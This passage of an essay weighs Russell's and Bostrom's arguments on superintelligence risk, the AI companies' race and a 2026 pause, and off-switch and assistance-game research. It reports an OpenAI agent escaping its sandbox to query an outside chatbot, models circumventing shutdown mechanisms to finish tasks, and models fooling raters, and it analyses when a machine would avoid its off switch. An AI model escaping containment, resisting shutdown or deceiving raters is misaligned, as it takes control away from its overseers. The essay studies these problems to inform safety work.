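A heart patient decides for himself whether to have an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Bostrom's calculation could still be useful as advice to the patient, whoever decides. But Bostrom himself points out that the old and the sick have reason to want an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait, and a surgeon would not operate on a whole ward at once just because the average patient would benefit.

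Bostrom also sets aside future generations, saying he will leave them for later work. He notes that his own 2003 paper found that, when future people are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Häggström finds the omission uncharacteristic, since Bostrom made his name by arguing for the importance of people in the far future. Many people also care about what happens after they die. A parent who would accept a risky operation for herself may refuse one that could also kill her children and end her family line.

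Another, stranger consequence of the person-affecting view is that the simplest model can count the certain death of most people as an improvement. In a footnote, Bostrom allows his probability of extinction to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen by lottery, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. People would live 42 more years on average, compared with 40 without the machine. In one respect, this is also better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children.

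Bostrom can answer that a longer average life doesn't by itself make a choice acceptable, and that killing people by lottery differs morally from letting a technology go ahead. Both points are fair. But if a longer average life doesn't settle whether the lottery is acceptable, it doesn't settle whether the gamble on superintelligence is either. Bostrom has shown that never building superintelligence would be a huge loss, which Russell's analogy leaves out, but he hasn't shown that a company may decide to take the risk for everyone else.

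### Why the companies say they cannot stop

Russell thinks a race between companies keeps their executives from stopping, and he has told a story about it at least twice. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he said that one chief executive had described the scenarios as so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. In the podcast that Gardels wrote about in July, Russell said the executive expected governments otherwise to stay out until a bigger and perhaps irreversible disaster. Russell has not named the executive.

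Gardels describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. But Russell said that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both declared that they wanted to stop and would do so if everyone else agreed. A player in a true prisoner's dilemma would cheat on such an agreement. If the two men meant what they said, they are in a more hopeful situation called an assurance game, where each player will stop once he can trust the others to stop. Inspectors who could verify that rivals' data centres were idle might then be enough, and governments would have less need for punishments.

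The companies describe the race in more flattering terms. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) calls the company's work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the lead to those who care less. The constitution also acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge because campaigning for safety would not be enough. It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead.

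Every company can use this defence, which weakens it. Häggström recounts how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company joined the race to make it safer, but also became another rival for the others to fear.

### The pause and the Accord

In the late summer of 2026, the companies came closer to stopping than ever before. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. By 11 September, Altman was talking to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

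In *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, the *Beijing News* journalist 罗 (2026) reports that Amodei then published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace, with permanent outside overseers, limits on capabilities and compulsory checkpoints. Altman and Elon Musk said he was right, and Hassabis called the proposal a step in the right direction. Russell's claim that the chief executives wanted to disarm no longer rested mainly on private conversations, since four of them had now publicly supported slowing down. Slowing down is still much less than stopping.

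On 20 September an OpenAI agent, asked to identify the author of an article, found a gap in its sandbox and used it to question a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff, unsure whether to halt the training, took two and a half hours to do so. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

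This counts against the strongest version of Russell's claim. Altman's company paused alone, and its investors did not fire him, even though he had also delayed selling shares to the public that year, saying that too much safety work remained. But the pause lasted eleven days. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and notes that a front-runner can use some of its lead for safety work before a rival catches up. An eleven-day pause fits within that lead, but the pause Russell wants, until somebody solves the problem of control, would exceed it.

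OpenAI did not solve that problem before resuming either. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are sensible improvements to containment. The episode also weakens the argument that careful companies should stay in front, since one of the companies making that argument had not managed to follow its own emergency plan.

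On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow in January.

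Russell's anonymous executive was too pessimistic in one respect, because the government acted without a Chernobyl-scale disaster, though it did not regulate. Auditors and safety teams may catch a reckless company, but they don't require anyone to stop. Because the promises are voluntary, each company has little assurance that its rivals will keep theirs. All six companies are American, so the Accord does nothing about the fear of losing to China. The Accord also isn't public permission, at least by Häggström's standard, because voters had no say in it.

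Some observers doubt the companies' motives. The *Beijing News* article points out that the companies calling for a general slowdown are the ones in the lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The sandbox escapes did happen, though, and a slowdown could be a good rule even if it suits a company that is ahead.

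### Whether the race is an excuse

Häggström insists that explaining a behaviour does not automatically excuse it. He compares the companies to people who always take more than their share of a common resource because they expect everyone else to do the same.

The race excuses some things. If an executive's resignation or a long pause by his company would only hand the work to someone more reckless, it is hard to blame him for not doing either. But this excuse holds only if his company is more careful than its rivals and he wants the race to end. An executive loses this excuse if he says that only governments can stop the race while his company lobbies against laws that would stop it. He also remains responsible for whatever he can do alone, such as holding back a model that fails its tests, as OpenAI did in September.

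A company leader cannot bind his competitors. Only governments can, so Russell now accuses them of dereliction. Bostrom warns that governments could do it badly. A ban that exempts national security work might push development into secret military programmes, and strict worldwide enforcement might need an alarming amount of surveillance. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check. Häggström doubts that China would be the obstacle, since its leaders have no more desire than America's to destroy the world.

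## "Human Compatible" and the demand for proof of safety

Russell thinks he has the beginnings of a much safer way to build AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he traced the danger to a design choice that AI researchers made decades ago and could still reverse.

### The standard model and King Midas

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A chess program's objective is checkmate, and a navigation app's is to reach a destination. Problems arise when a powerful machine's objective leaves out something important. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In one of the book's examples, a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic does so in a way that suffocates humanity. Russell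 told the Senate forum in 2023 that social media had already produced a mild case of the problem, because algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate people and polarise societies.

A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the Midas stories hard to believe. She argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and values, so a machine able to re-engineer the oceans would know better than to suffocate everyone. But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by other researchers, who gave AI models a series of tasks and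 warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got round the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, even though models like these can explain what a shutdown instruction means.

Russell's diagnosis fits language models less well than it fits chess programs. Language models begin without any objective in the world, which Russell thinks is worse, because they may pick up "all-too-human goals" that nobody chose, such as persuading people. His remedy is also harder to apply to them, because engineers can't simply replace goals they never wrote down.

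Companies then train the models to give answers that people rate highly, which again gives the models a fixed objective. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that a model trained this way can earn high ratings by fooling the raters and has little reason to ask users what they meant.

### The three principles

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for the people who design AI:

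1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. An assistance game is a mathematical version of the principles, in which a person and a machine share the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine therefore has to learn by watching, asking and accepting correction. Russell's goal is provably beneficial AI, and he hopes to get the proofs from these games.

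### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a very small assistance game to examine when a machine has reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine has a plan but doesn't know whether the person would like it. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

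Suppose the machine believes that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a person who knows what the plan is worth to her: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring to her is better by 6 because she blocks the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The machine leaves the switch alone without being programmed to obey, because it can learn from her decision whether the plan would do harm.

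People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*,

which still beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. She can be only slightly better than a coin and the machine will still ask her.

This tolerance depends on the machine's doubt. A machine already certain that the plan is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − *e*) by deferring, so it gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking anyone else. Well before it reaches certainty, it has little patience for human error:

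| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

This is the known weak point of the approach, because a machine that is confident and wrong is the one people most need to switch off. Russell's safeguard is that the machine should never rule out any possible human preference. In the last row of the table the machine still has some doubt, but it defers only to someone who errs less than once in 500 decisions. Higher stakes make it more willing to defer. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000,000 instead of −20, a doubt of 1 in 1,000 would make acting alone worth about −990, so the machine would not act alone. The safeguard therefore works if the machine recognises that it might be about to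 cause a catastrophe.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledged other limits. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants keeps it deferential but makes it less useful. And if the machine can learn about preferences in some other way, it may disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself. Ten years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this last problem as a way deference can fail.

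### What later papers changed

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. Its approach allows different error rates for good and bad plans, so deferring in the example above is worth 7 − 7*x* − 6*y*, where *x* is the chance that the person blocks a good plan and *y* the chance that she allows a bad one. If she allows everything, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, and deferring is worth 1, the same as not asking. The off switch therefore gives no protection if the machine can talk her into anything.

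The 2016 paper takes the machine's beliefs as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, had the machine learn them from a person's choices. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices, learners that kept track of their own uncertainty sometimes deferred to the person, while a learner that kept only its single best estimate never did. They compare that learner to an ordinary neural network, which gives some reason to doubt that the systems companies build now would defer.

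Their later paper also finds a problem in the data. Companies usually train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, often without letting them say that two answers can't be compared. A person forced to choose between such answers may choose differently the next time. This inconsistency looks like irrationality to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer to that person.

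*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Russell, weakened the original result further by dropping the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. The machine may then avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, it may expect her to block a plan that she would allow if she had seen the same evidence. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. People want superhuman AI largely because it would know things they don't, so this gap in knowledge is the normal case.

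Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on uncertainty alone. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it, although they admit that this is hard to teach from examples of people's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities can guarantee corrigibility in a one-round version of Garber's game. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine that gives shutdown instructions strict priority would obey them even if it was right and the person was wrong. That drawback seems worth accepting, but such a priority departs from Russell's idea that satisfying preferences should be the machine's only aim.

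### Training a machine this way

Until recently, researchers had trained machines only on tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and his co-authors, who include Russell, built one in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant has to work out how to help. A standard training method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to do almost nothing.

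Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero could infer the mistake and break the other misplaced blocks.

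Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to do the same with a language model. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the user got what she wanted. This might well produce a better assistant, but any guarantee would depend on two more systems whose workings nobody understands.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language model coding assistant to write only up to the point where the programmer has a real decision to make. It uses the programmer's freedom to choose as a proxy for whatever she wants. This objective is better for users than maximizing clicks, but designers still fixed it in advance.

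*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also coauthored, presents the first efficient methods that provably let a person and a machine learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair gets at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

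The proof assumes that the machine learns after every round how well it did, and that its actions don't change what the person wants. Russell himself says that social media algorithms change what people want.

### What a proof could cover

These theorems describe idealised players. To call a trained neural network provably safe, someone would have to show that it behaves like the player in the theorem, and nobody knows how to do that for a network with billions of parameters.

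*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, instead proposes using a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier may produce a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates it. The world model can leave out detail as long as it covers every effect relevant to safety and, where possible, errs on the side of caution.

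A regulator could compare an upper limit of this kind with Russell's threshold of 1 in 100 million. Testing alone could never show that the risk is below that threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure, and in this case a single failure would mean human extinction.

The obvious objection is that the verifier proves something only about the model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. If the model leaves out a way for the AI to cause harm, people can die even though the proof is flawless. Engineers have a fair idea of which forces act on a bridge, but an equally good model for a superintelligence would have to include how millions of people respond to what it tells them.

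Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI system Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

People can trust the proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones. This largely answers the complaint that formal proof is too slow and expensive for industry.

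The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. Unlike a crash, harm to humanity has no exact definition. The proofs also cover only the libraries, not what Claude itself might do.

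Such proofs could still make AI safer if engineers applied them to the software around a model. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 went through a gap in its sandbox. A proof that a sandbox has no such gap would be valuable, although it would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to let it out.

### Red lines

Russell's proposed rules allow for some of these difficulties. Because "safe" is too vague to test, he suggested to the Senate forum that developers should at least have to prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things. His examples were copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. If a system crossed one of these red lines, regulators would immediately take it off the market. This would apply to every copy of an open-source system, so each copy would have to register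 itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. By January 2026 his examples also included posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

Compliance is much easier to prove for some of these lines than for others. Self-replication involves files, permissions and network connections, which engineers can describe exactly. Defamation depends on whether a damaging statement about someone is true, so a proof would need the facts about everyone the system might mention.

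Russell accepts that a system could comply with every red line and still be dangerous. He wants the rules partly because they would force companies to learn how to make their systems predictable. That is a good reason for a demanding law, but if no existing system can meet its requirements, the law will keep every system off the market until one can.

### Is it a ban?

The October 2025 statement that Russell signed used the word "prohibition" for its conditional ban on superintelligence. Russell said at the time that the proposal was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. He had faced the same complaint about a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and replied on a World Economic Forum podcast that the pause was meant to let regulation catch up.

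Russell has a reasonable case. Requiring proof of safety would not ban AI, just as requiring trials for new medicines does not ban medicine. The rule also would not affect most useful AI. Russell points out that the models that predict the shapes of proteins, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024, have little to do with AGI.

Critics can reply that a drug company knows what a trial is and what result it needs, whereas nobody can tell an AI developer what proof would be enough. If no developer can obtain a licence, the requirement is in practice a ban. If Bostrom is right that safety research will go fastest once there is a finished AGI to study, the ban would also delay the evidence needed to lift it. Russell made this objection harder to answer in January 2026 by saying that the acceptable risk of extinction would presumably be zero, because no proof about the real world can guarantee zero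 risk.

The critics are right that Russell is, in effect, proposing a ban on superintelligence today, with conditions for ending it. He would be more persuasive if he called it that and said what evidence would meet the conditions. The conditions matter to him. When the host of *The Diary of a CEO* asked in December 2025 whether he would press a button to stop all progress in AI, he said "not yet", because he still saw a decent chance that developers could guarantee safety.

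The charge in Russell's roulette argument doesn't depend on his research succeeding. If nobody finds a safe way to build superintelligence, companies still aren't entitled to build it dangerously. If the research did succeed, the charge would be more serious, because the executives would be taking a risk they could avoid.

His remedy depends much more on the research succeeding, or on somebody else's method working. If a safe method arrives within a few decades, Russell is asking people to wait for the benefits of superintelligence, but if none ever does, he is asking them to give up those benefits permanently, including any cure for ageing, and Bostrom's objection applies in full. Russell accepted that possibility in 2023, when he told the Senate "so be it", though he plainly hopes a method will be found.
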